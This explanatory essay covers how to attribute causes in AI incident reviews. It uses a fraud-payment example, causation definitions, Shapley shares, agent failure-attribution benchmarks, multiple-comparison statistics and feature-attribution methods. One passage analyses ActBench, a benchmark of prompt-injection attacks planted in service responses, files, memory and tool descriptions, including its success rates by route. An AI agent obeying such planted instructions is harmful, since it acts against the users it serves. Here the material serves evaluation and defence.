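Reviewers can also learn from an outcome. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkas won. After another Gurka victory, the judge should raise the estimated chance of a Gurka win above 50%. The victory may also show that some fact, such as the effect of extreme weather on British troops, mattered more than the judge had thought. Some hindsight bias may be a side effect of this kind of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* cites a 2023 finding by Groß, Kreis and colleagues that the bias appeared together with better estimates for new cases.

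How much a reviewer can learn from one outcome depends on what they already know. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards. Drawing a red card is evidence about the share of red cards in an unknown deck, but not in an ordinary deck, where the share is already known. Suppose the payment company had already released 100,000 payments with late scores, of which 50 were fraudulent. One more fraud would barely change its estimate of the risk. If it had released only 20 such payments, all genuine, the first fraud would be a good reason to reconsider the time limit.

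Baron and Hershey also accept using the outcome as a clue to what the decision maker knew. If a reviewer has no other information, a bad outcome is some reason to suspect a bad decision. The clue becomes less useful as the record improves, and it is useless once the reviewer knows everything relevant that the decision maker knew.

To work out which signals the payment program read, the reviewer has to separate the decision from its result. The release is evidence about the inputs, because the rule would have held the payment if it had received a list-match score of 0.80 or more. Unless the fraudster tampered with the pipeline, the later discovery of the fraud adds no evidence about the inputs, because the program would have read the same values if the payment had been honest.

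## What does it mean for one signal among several to be the cause?

Once a reviewer knows which values the payment program read, the reviewer still has to work out which of them changed the outcome. That depends on what counts as a cause, and the standard definitions give different answers for this payment.

### The but-for test

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened, everything else being equal. Halpern (2015) explains in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that lawyers use this test and that most recent philosophical definitions build on the same idea. He also separates the causes of one event from general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer". An incident review is about one event, and late scores might cause many of the company's fraud losses without having caused the one under review.

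Three facts about the payment matter: its list-match score was below 0.80, its behavior score arrived late, and the customer was on the trusted list. For a payment with a behavior score of 0.91, the company's rule comes down to this:

*release = low list-match score AND (late behavior score OR trusted customer)*

The reviewer can change one fact at a time and apply the rule again:

- With a list-match score of 0.80 or more, the program would have held the payment.
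- With the behavior score on time, the program would have received the 0.91 but released the payment anyway, because it trusted the customer.
- With an untrusted customer, the program would still have released the payment, because it had a zero in place of the 0.91.

Only the low list-match score passes the test. The late score and the trusted status were each enough to stop the behavior score from triggering a hold, so removing just one of them would not have changed the outcome. An outcome is called overdetermined when two or more factors were each enough to produce it.

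The list-match score is a but-for cause, but there is nothing to fix in it. It was probably correct, since nothing suggests that the name on the payment belonged on a watch list. A reviewer who tests the late score and the trusted status separately will find that neither was a but-for cause, although together they disabled the only check that could have caught this fraud.

The test also depends on the alternative the reviewer has in mind. A list-match score of 0.70 instead of 0.62 would have made no difference, so "the low score caused the release" is true only compared with a score of at least 0.80.

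### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, published a definition in 2001 that handles overdetermination. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. All three versions describe an event with variables and with equations that show how each variable depends on the others. A factor, or a set of factors, is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

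1. The factor and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the factor would have changed the outcome, possibly under special circumstances that the definition allows.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. If someone drops a lit cigarette and sneezes, the sneeze is not part of the cause of the fire.

The versions differ in which circumstances the second condition allows. Under the original version, the reviewer may give other variables values that they did not have, with some restrictions, and apply the but-for test under those values. To test the late score, the reviewer can suppose that the customer was not trusted. The program would then have held the payment if the score had been on time and released it if the score had been late, so the late score is a cause. By the same reasoning, the trusted status is also a cause, so the release has three causes.

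This freedom can let the definition count something as a cause when it played no part in the event. In one of Halpern's examples, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills a prisoner with a different gun. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 revision does not. In an AI incident, a score that no program read is much like B's unfired gun.

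Under the stricter modified definition, the reviewer may hold other variables at their actual values but may not give them new ones. The customer was trusted, so the reviewer cannot suppose otherwise when testing the late score alone. Neither the late score nor the trusted status is now a cause by itself, but the two together are a cause, and each is part of it, because changing both would have led to a hold. The low list-match score is still a cause by itself, because a but-for cause counts as a cause under all three versions.

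Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

### How the order of the checks matters

The choice of variables can change the answer even when the definition stays the same. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. If the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, nothing distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Once the reviewer adds variables for whose rock hit, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. Under the modified definition, the reviewer can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and the bottle would then survive without Suzy's throw.

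Now suppose the payment company had written its program to check the trusted list only after receiving a behavior score of at least 0.90. This version would make the same decision as the other one for every payment, but in this run it would have received a zero and never opened the trusted list. A reviewer who adds a variable for "the trusted list overrode a high score" would record that this did not happen. With that fact held fixed, an on-time score of 0.91 would have led to a hold. The late score is now a cause by itself, like Suzy's throw, and the trusted status is no longer part of a cause.

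A review that reported this would be correct under the modified definition but would still mislead the company, because a faster network alone would not have stopped the payment. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern raise a similar doubt about the bottle. The argument that Suzy was the cause depends on imagining that Billy throws and misses, even though his aim is perfect. They suggest that the definition could exclude such unreasonable circumstances.

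### Why the 0.91 caused nothing

The score and its late arrival are separate candidates for the cause. The program never read the 0.91, so that value made no difference. Even if the score had arrived on time, it would not be a cause under the original definition either, because a score of 0.91 can only make a hold more likely. The flag in "Our model flagged it" would have counted against the decision if the program had read it.

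*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed system for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, builds this point into its procedure. It checks whether the effect of each message reached the state that produced the harm before it compares what happened with any alternative. A message that fails this check, as both the 0.91 and the unread note would, gets a responsibility of zero, whatever its content.

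A missing message can be a cause. Du and Chen give the example of a supervisor who never sends a required order to halt. They include an omission as a variable only if somebody had a duty to act. Countless things fail to happen before any accident, so this rule keeps the list of candidates finite. Nobody at the payment company had required the program to read the note. If company policy had required it, the missing connection would be a fourth candidate. It would also be a but-for cause, assuming the program would have held any payment with such a warning.

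### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern give each factor a degree of responsibility instead of a yes-or-no answer. The degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. A factor that is not a cause gets 0. They use the original definition of a cause.

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes has a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing any one of them changes the result. After an 11–0 win, five other votes would have to change before any one vote could change the result, so each has a degree of 1/6.

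For the payment, the list-match score has a degree of 1. The late score has a degree of 1/2 because the release would depend on it only after one other change, to the trusted status. The trusted status also has a degree of 1/2, for the same reason. Each degree shows how close the outcome came to depending on that factor. The degrees are not shares of a whole, so they can add up to 2. In the version of the program that checks the score first, the late score's degree would rise to 1 and the trusted status's degree would fall to 0, unless the reviewer rules out the unreasonable circumstance described above.

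Degrees of responsibility do not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

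The difference is large for the engineer who set the 200-millisecond limit. Suppose they expected that one late score in 100 would be 0.90 or higher, that half of those would belong to trusted customers, and that all the payments would have low list-match scores. The lateness of a score would have a responsibility of 0 in 99% of cases, 1/2 in 0.5% and 1 in 0.5%, which gives a degree of blame of 0.0075. A reviewer who knows about this payment would put the degree of blame at 1/2. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories have used what the person knew beforehand, what they should have known and what they knew afterward. A review should therefore state which of these it uses.

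### Shapley shares

A company that wants to divide the loss between teams needs shares that add up to one. It can calculate them with the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. The reviewer starts by changing all three facts about the payment, so that the list-match score is at least 0.80, the behavior score arrives on time and the customer is untrusted. The program would hold this payment. The reviewer then restores the actual facts one at a time and notes which one turns the hold into a release. Because the result depends on the order in which the facts are restored, the reviewer repeats this for all six orders.

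| Order in which the facts return | Decision after each one | Fact that causes the switch |
|---|---|---|
| List score, late score, trusted status | Hold, release, release | Late score |
| List score, trusted status, late score | Hold, release, release | Trusted status |
| Late score, list score, trusted status | Hold, release, release | List score |
| Late score, trusted status, list score | Hold, hold, release | List score |
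| Trusted status, list score, late score | Hold, release, release | List score |
| Trusted status, late score, list score | Hold, hold, release | List score |

A fact's share is the fraction of orders in which it causes the switch. The list-match score gets 4/6, or 2/3, and the other two get 1/6 each.

Now suppose the reviewer treats the list-match score as background, because it was correct, and leaves it out of the candidates. It stays at 0.62 throughout, so only two orders remain. The late score causes the switch in one order and the trusted status causes it in the other, so each gets a share of 1/2. The late score's share has tripled, although nothing about the event has changed.

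| Fact | But-for test | Original Halpern-Pearl | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Shapley share without the list score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low list-match score | Cause | Cause | Cause | 1 | 2/3 | – |
| Late behavior score | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Trusted status | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

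Adding a candidate can also change the shares. If the reviewer includes the missing connection between the note and the program, there are 24 possible orders. The list-match score and the missing connection get 5/12 each, and the late score and the trusted status fall to 1/12 each. The team that runs the scoring service would bear anywhere from a twelfth to a half of the loss, depending on which candidates the reviewer included.

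Degrees of responsibility stay at 1, 1/2 and 1/2 throughout. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) draws the same contrast in general terms, saying that degrees of responsibility can be compared across models, while a Shapley-based value compares the factors within one model. It also gives an example of a weakness in the degrees. Players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three get a degree of 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value accounts for every such combination.

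The but-for test can find a single change that would have stopped the payment, and the modified definition can find the smallest combinations of changes that would have. Shapley shares are suited to dividing a loss among several parties who have agreed to split it. Precise fractions do not protect against hindsight attribution if the reviewer chooses the measure and the candidate causes after seeing the results.

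### Three rules for naming one step

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it fails, and each step depends on earlier ones. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the task of identifying which component and step were responsible. They have proposed several rules for choosing the step, and these rules can lead to different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures. The paper defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as decisive.

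*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents another collection, TraceElephant. It treats the responsible step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails, and it allows for components whose job is to catch errors. If one agent invents a fact and a checker two steps later should have noticed but did not, the responsible step is the checker's, because the run could still have recovered until then.

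*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) looks for the cause by rerunning the agent. The method keeps everything before a given step, has the same model decide that step again, and runs the system to the end, repeating this many times. It defines the cause as the last step at which deciding again still measurably changes the outcome. Shah chooses the last step because a rerun from an early, irrelevant step also makes every later decision again, including the one that mattered, so changing the irrelevant step may appear to prevent the failure.

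Suppose the payment company replaces its fixed rule with a team of agents. A customer's bank details have changed, and company policy requires a phone call to confirm them. The agents release the payment although nobody has made the call. The last column shows what happens when the company restarts the run 100 times from each step.

| Step | What happened | Payments held after a restart |
|---|---|---|
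| 1. Planner | Tells the researcher to look for proof of the call in the customer's emails instead of the call log | 71 |
| 2. Researcher | Finds an email from the fraudster that mentions a call, and reports that the customer confirmed the details by phone | 60 |
| 3. Checker | Has the job of comparing the report with the call log, but approves it without opening the log | 0 |
| 4. Payment tool | Sends the money | 0 |

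The Who&When rule selects step 1, because if the planner had sent the researcher to the call log and the later steps had followed correctly, the agents would have found no call and held the payment. The TraceElephant rule selects step 3, because the checker's job was to catch this error. The Causal Agent Replay rule selects step 2, because the researcher often draws a different conclusion when rerun on the same emails. Rerunning the checker never helps, since it approves the same report every time.

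The disagreement over whether to select step 2 or step 3 comes from the word "feasible". If it covers only what these agents would do when run again, failure is already inevitable after step 2, and the TraceElephant rule selects the same step as Causal Agent Replay. Chen and colleagues' allowance for checkers also depends on what a component was supposed to do. A rerun cannot show that the checker failed in its duty, because a component that makes the same mistake every time looks the same as one that had no choice.

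The Who&When rule has a different weakness. It assumes that the later steps are adjusted to be correct, so a literal reading could select an early mistake that another agent had already repaired. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by requiring that the error remain unrepaired at the end. It also excludes later steps that merely pass an existing error along, so a checker's failure to catch an error would not be selected instead of the error itself.

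These choices can change the answer substantially. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, marked three points in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, the point of no recovery by around step 12, and the first visible sign by around step 16. A reviewer who starts from the visible sign may be starting about nine steps after the decisive error.

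### Should a review name a single cause?

One argument for naming a single cause is that later mistakes often follow from an earlier one. *HPFA* (2026), a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, selects the earliest step whose replacement could rescue the result, and treats later steps that could also be repaired as consequences of that one rather than separate causes. This reasoning partly fits the researcher's error in the agents' run, since the planner had sent the researcher to the wrong place. It fits the checker's error less well, because the checker had its own instructions to open the call log.

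There are also practical reasons to name a single cause. A company can't fix everything at once, and a report that lists nine contributing factors may leave nobody in charge of any of them. Official forms may ask for "the likely cause". Researchers need one correct answer to score a method automatically, but that need should not decide what a review reports. *SIRCA* (2026), another attribution method, normally returns a set of causes. It has an optional last stage that picks one, which its designers say is only there to suit benchmarks that require a single step.

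In some failures, no single mistake was decisive. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sets these aside in a category called "diffuse" failures. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied 47 failed runs by a coding agent, estimating its chance of success after each step by restarting it many times. In 17 runs, at least half of the total drop in that chance came at one step. In the other 30, the drop was spread over several steps. This is a small sample from one agent, although a second agent's runs split similarly, 20 to 40.

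Shen and colleagues offer graded shares as an alternative. They divide each step's drop in the chance of success by the chance at the start, so the shares of a failed run add up to one. In the payment agents' run, the chance of a hold was 71% before the planner acted, 60% before the researcher acted and 0% afterward. The planner's share is therefore 11/71, or about 15%, and the researcher's is about 85%. The checker's share is zero, because this measure too depends on what the agents would do rather than what they should have done.

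Experts also disagree about which step to name as the cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that such differences are often reasonable, because people have different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. One analyst may expect the agents to start with a web search, while another accepts starting with writing code. The paper proposes ranking the steps by how many experts marked them.

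That ranking is a sensible order for investigating, but agreement among the experts does not establish a cause. All three read the log knowing that the run had failed, so they could share a hindsight bias. Disagreement does not show that a failure had several causes either, since some of the experts may be wrong.

Du and Chen have a different objection to naming a single culprit, which is that one name cannot represent overdetermination, an omission or an effect that never arrived. They report separately what each party was supposed to do, whether it did so, whether that made a difference, and what harm followed. This lets reviewers record a fault that had no effect. For example, if the list-match score had also arrived late, its service would have missed the time limit without changing anything, because zero and 0.62 are both below 0.80.

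On balance, the evidence favors naming a single cause only when one change would have prevented the outcome and the alternatives would not. It also favors stating the rule used to choose that cause. Where several factors combined, describing the combination is more useful than naming any one of them. For the original payment, the company could write that the list-match score gave no reason for a hold, and that the late score and the trusted list each prevented the behavior score from triggering one.

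## How easily does a search through many signals turn up a false cause?

The payment company can describe that combination because its program followed a written rule, which a reviewer can apply again with different values. Reviewers often have no such rule and search the log for something alarming instead. The more signals they look at, the more likely they are to find an alarming one, even if it had nothing to do with the incident.

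Suppose a pipeline produces *k* signals, and each looks alarming in a share *p* of cases where nothing went wrong. If the signals are independent, all of them look normal in such a case with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one looks alarming with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With eight signals at 10% each, a reviewer would find at least one alarming signal in 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, of harmless payments.

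| Number of signals | Each alarming in 1% of ordinary cases | In 5% | In 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 8 | 8% | 34% | 57% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99% |

Real signals are rarely independent. If the eight signals were copies of one another, the chance of at least one alarm would be only 10%. If they were four pairs of copies, it would be 34%. If no two ever looked alarming together, it would be 80%, the maximum for any pattern of correlation.

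When signals tend to rise together, a case is less likely to have any false alarms, but the average stays at 0.8 per case because the alarms come in clusters. A cluster looks like corroboration. For example, a customer's new phone might raise the behavior score, set off a device warning and prompt a note from the language model, so the reviewer would see three alarms with a single cause.

### One analysis can still be a search

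A reviewer who looked at only one signal can still face the higher risk of a false finding that comes from searching many. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why this happens in scientific statistics. A researcher who looks at the data and then runs a single test may well have run a different test if the data had come out differently, and the chance of a false finding depends on all of those possible tests. Gelman and Loken call the untaken choices forking paths and stress that honest researchers face them too.

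In their example, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a math test depending on whether its questions are about health care or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, the researcher can say that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher runs only one test and has a sensible reason for it, but would have had an equally sensible reason to run the other if the data had been different.

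The payment reviewer opens the note about changed bank details because the fraud involved changed bank details. If the fraudster had used a stolen phone, the reviewer would have opened the device record instead. So *k* in the formula should be the number of signals the reviewer would have been ready to blame, however few they opened. Gelman makes this point briefly in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), writing that the problem exists "as long as the analysis is affected by the data that were seen".

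A p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. It therefore depends on data that did not occur, and it makes sense only if the analysis would have been the same for those data. This is why it matters what a reviewer would have done with a different log, even though nobody can observe that and Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to criticize people on that basis.

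Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much a few such choices raise the false-positive rate. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect and analyzed each sample in several common ways. The usual threshold for significance should produce a false positive 5% of the time. The table shows how often at least one analysis was significant.

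| What the researcher was free to choose | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| A: Which of two correlated outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| B: Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first test on 20 | 7.7% |
| C: Whether to adjust for gender or look for a gender difference | 11.7% |
| D: Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
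| All four | 60.7% |

Choice A also shows the effect of correlation. Three independent tests would have given 14.3% instead of 9.5%.

Choice B resembles a reviewer who keeps reading the log until they find something. In a more extreme version, the researcher started with 10 observations per group, tested again after each new one, and stopped at the first significant result or on reaching 50 per group. The false-positive rate rose to 22%.

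Simmons and colleagues then used this kind of freedom on real data. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the age of the students' fathers, they reported that the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger by date of birth than the other group (p = 0.040).

### How one wire comparison hides many

In the examples so far, the person can list the choices. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) describes a search that a forensic examiner may not notice. When a tool cuts a wire, its blade leaves fine parallel scratches on the cut end. To test whether a suspect's tool made the cut, the examiner uses it to cut a sheet of similar metal and compares the scratches. The examiner then reports one conclusion about one tool and one wire.

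But the blade is longer than the wire is wide, and nobody knows which part of the blade touched the wire, so the examiner has to slide the wire along the test cut to find where the scratches line up best. Each position is another chance for a coincidental match.

Vanderplas and colleagues give the example of an examiner comparing a wire 2 mm across with a blade 15 mm long. The wire fits along the blade 7.5 times without overlap, and the blade has two sides, so the examiner makes at least 15 comparisons. Software that slides a digital scan along the blade one pixel (0.645 micrometers) at a time makes about 20,000 comparisons per side, or 40,000 in all. Neighboring positions share almost all their surface, so these comparisons are far from independent, and Vanderplas and colleagues treat 40,000 only as an upper bound.

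They found no studies of error rates for wires, so they used rates from three studies of similar scratches on bullets and cartridge cases. They then applied the same formula as for the eight signals.

| Chance of a false match in one comparison | In 10 comparisons | In 100 | In 1,000 | Most comparisons that keep it within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.24% (highest of the three studies) | 52.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 1 |
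| 2.00% (all three pooled) | 18.3% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 5 |
| 0.70% | 6.8% | 50.7% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 0.45% (lowest) | 4.5% | 36.6% | 98.9% | 23 |
| 0.01% (for comparison) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 1,053 |

At the pooled rate, the 15 comparisons in the small case give a 26% chance of at least one false match. Examiners who also try several cutting angles or tools add more comparisons. Vanderplas (2025), in a talk with the same title, counted about 982 cm of easily accessible blade in her own house. A 2 mm wire would fit along it about 4,900 times.

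These percentages are rough. Vanderplas thinks the pooled rate is probably too low for wires, because bullets have extra structure that helps examiners align them. Another group of statisticians reviewed the firearms studies in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) and concluded that all of them were so flawed that examiners' error rates remain unknown. How the risk grows with the number of comparisons is much better established than the error rate for a single comparison.

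Vanderplas and colleagues want examiners to report the total length or area of the evidence and of the surfaces they made to compare with it, so that others can estimate the number of comparisons. After a database search, examiners should report how many items they searched, how many results came back and how many they compared by hand. In the Williams case, the search covered about 49 million photos and returned 486 candidates, but the number compared by hand is unknown.

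### A share that reflects how the test was built

A signal can also look like a cause because it is common everywhere. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs that tests whether AI agents take unsafe actions. ActBench pairs each harmless task with a version that contains an attack. In some pairs, the attack is in a service response, which is data that an outside service returns to the agent. In others, it is in a local file, the agent's memory or a tool's description.

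Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label the route in 266 of the 300 pairs. ActBench's designers had put the attack in a service response in 84.6% of those pairs, and 84.9% of the successful attacks came through service responses, so the successes were split almost exactly as the attempts were. A security team that saw only the 84.9% figure might put most of its effort into filtering service responses.

| | Service responses | Local files, memory and tool descriptions |
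|---|---|---|
| Labeled task pairs | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Runs with an attack | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Successful attacks | 7,810 (84.9%) | 1,389 (15.1%) |
| Success rate | 57.9% | 56.5% |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then adjusted for the attack method and the type of unsafe behavior. The odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for the local routes, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. That interval includes 1, which would mean equal odds, so the data are consistent with a real advantage for either route or with no difference.

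A different calculation seems to reverse the result. Among runs in which Pakhomov and Nijkamp could find the moment when the agent first saw the attack, the attack succeeded in 58.5% of those using service responses and 65.8% of those using local routes. But they found that moment in 97% of the service runs and only 69% of the local ones, so the reversal may reflect which runs were missing. They had required at least 70% before looking at any outcomes, and because 69% fell just short, they declared the measurement unusable.

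### Counting what the reviewer examined

The simplest remedy is to report every signal the reviewer examined, including those that looked normal. Simmons and colleagues similarly ask researchers to list all the variables they collected and all the conditions they ran. They suggest the word "only", as in "participants reported only their age and gender", which commits the writer to a complete list.

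*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 19 coding agents, which are AI systems that fix software bugs. Among tasks that needed only a small fix, it compared 12 that no agent solved with 25 that every agent solved, on 90 features. Five features differed significantly. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about that many, since 5% of 90 is 4.5.

The strength of each difference also matters. Two of the five had p-values of 0.001 or less, and chance would produce only about 0.09 such results among 90. These two, which both concerned the tests that the fix had to pass, therefore deserve more attention than the other three. Readers could not have worked this out if Mehtiyev and Assunção had reported only the five significant features.

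### Control cases

To estimate the signals' false-alarm rates, the reviewer can run the same search on control cases, which resemble the incident but ended without harm. The payment reviewer could take 100 released payments from the same week that proved genuine and look for the most alarming signal in each. If 60 of them contain something as suspicious as the note, the note is weak evidence. This comparison also accounts for correlation between signals, because the signals in the control cases are correlated in the same way. It works only if the reviewer searches the control cases as thoroughly as the incident.

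Without control cases, a useless signal can look informative. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an error detector for AI models' written solutions to math problems. The detector flagged 12% of the failed solutions in which a model had chosen the wrong plan but carried it out correctly, and 18.3% of the correct solutions. A reviewer who saw only the failures would have taken each flag as a sign of the error.

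The choice of control cases can reverse a finding. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reported that coding agents take more steps when they fail, which suggests that a long run is a warning sign. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared each agent's failures with its own successes and found the same pattern for all 19 agents, with failed runs 14% to 112% longer. But agents both take more steps and fail more often on harder tasks. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

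The second comparison also has a weakness, because it mixes strong agents with weak ones, and strong agents may simply work longer. Neither comparison shows how an extra step affects a particular run. The reviewer should match control cases on other things that affect the outcome, but not on the suspected signal. If every control payment came from a trusted customer, the reviewer couldn't learn anything about the effect of trusted status from the comparison.

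ActBench's harmless twins are another kind of control. Agents failed 13.5% of the harmless tasks paired with service-response attacks and 8.8% of those paired with local attacks. The two sets of tasks therefore differed even without an attack, which is another reason not to attribute a difference in outcomes to the attack route.

### Showing the result under every reasonable choice

Even with a full count and good control cases, the reviewer must make some arbitrary choices, such as how high a score must be to count as alarming. A multiverse analysis repeats the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and shows all the results. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method using a 2013 study by Durante and colleagues as an example. That study had reported that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single.

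In the first experiment, with 275 women, the reported p-value was 0.012. Steegen et al. listed other choices the researchers could have made, mostly taken from the researchers' own earlier papers. There were five ways to decide which days of the cycle counted as fertile, and three ways to classify women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". Together with choices about estimating cycle dates and excluding participants, this gave 120 versions of the data. Only seven of them (about 6%) produced a significant result, which is close to what chance would give.

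The second experiment, with 502 women, was less clear-cut. For religiosity, 88 of 210 versions of the analysis gave a significant result. Most of the versions that counted the ambiguous group as being in a relationship did not, and Steegen et al. concluded from this that the survey needed a better question about relationship status. Fixing one analysis in advance would not have revealed the problem, because it produces only one of the 210 results.

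An incident reviewer could vary the alarm threshold, the part of the log to search and the control cases. If a language model labels the log entries, the reviewer could also vary the prompt. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that changing the prompt could produce very different results from the same data, and that two models made opposite kinds of errors when labeling hate speech. It recommends comparing at least two combinations of model and prompt.

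One of the method's inventors has helped describe its limits. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out that researchers can disagree about which analyses belong in the set. Two teams ran such analyses on the same surveys of teenagers. One concluded that any link between digital technology and well-being was small, while the other found a substantial negative link for girls who used social media.

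Rohrer and colleagues also warn against mixing different questions. The late score's share of the payment loss ranged from a twelfth to a half because there were different ways to divide the loss, not because what happened was uncertain. And if 90 of 120 analyses identify the late score as the cause, the probability that it was the cause is not 75%, because the analyses overlap and some may be worse than others.

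### Do error rates apply to a single incident?

One could object that these percentages describe long series of cases, while an incident happens once. Whatever the percentage, the late score either mattered to this payment or it did not.

The error rate, however, describes the reviewer's method, which can be unreliable whether the reviewer uses it once or many times. A wire examination also concerns a single crime, in which the suspect's tool either cut the wire or did not, but a court still needs to know how often such an examination would match the wrong tool.

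The rates also affect how confident a reviewer should be about the single case. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that one of eight signals reveals the cause, and that the right signal would certainly look alarming. The reviewer is then told that a search of all eight found at least one alarm. This result is certain if the theory is right and has a 57% chance of occurring if it is wrong, so it raises the probability of the theory only from 50% to 64%. If the reviewer had named one particular signal before the search, an alarm from that signal would have raised the probability to 91%.

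The objection is stronger for the choice of rate. A note about changed bank details might appear with 2% of all payments but with 60% of payments where the details had in fact changed. No formula determines which group this payment belongs to, so the reviewer should state the group used and show the result for another group too.

Error rates also cannot replace direct evidence about how the decision was made. The unread note did not cause the release, however rare such notes are. A search for unusual signals would miss the one but-for cause, the low list-match score, because every payment the program releases has a low score.

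## Can a model's explanation show which signal it used?

Anyone can read the payment program's rule. If a model had made the decision, its inner workings would be too complicated to read that way, so the reviewer might turn to an explanation instead. Analysts can produce one by scoring the model's inputs or by switching off parts of the model to see what changes. A language model may also have written out its reasoning before it answered.

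An explanation covers the output of one model, which may not be the decision under review. Learning exactly why its fraud model gave a behavior score of 0.91 would not help the payment company explain the release, because the program that made the decision never read that score.

### Scoring the inputs

A feature attribution method gives each input, or feature, a number for how much it contributed to one output. LIME and SHAP are two of the best known. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game and calculates their Shapley values, comparing the case with a reference set of other cases.

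Suppose the fraud model starts at 0.11, adds 0.10 for each $1,000 of the payment up to a maximum of 0.50, and adds 0.30 if the customer is using a new device. A $9,000 payment from a new device then scores 0.91.

| Method | Contribution of the amount | Contribution of the new device |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, with small changes to the amount | 0 | 0.30 |
| SHAP, compared with $1,000 from a known device | 0.40 | 0.30 |
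| SHAP, compared with $4,000 from a known device | 0.10 | 0.30 |

LIME gives the amount no weight because a payment of $8,900 or $9,100 would get the same score. SHAP gives it a weight that depends on what counts as an ordinary payment. All three rows are correct, but they differ on which feature mattered most.

Some versions of SHAP can credit an input that the model doesn't use, because they fill in a missing feature based on related ones. If new devices and new addresses always appeared together, such a version would split the credit for the device evenly between the two, although this model doesn't use addresses.

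*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked regions of a picture similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

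Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often run into such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know what to do.

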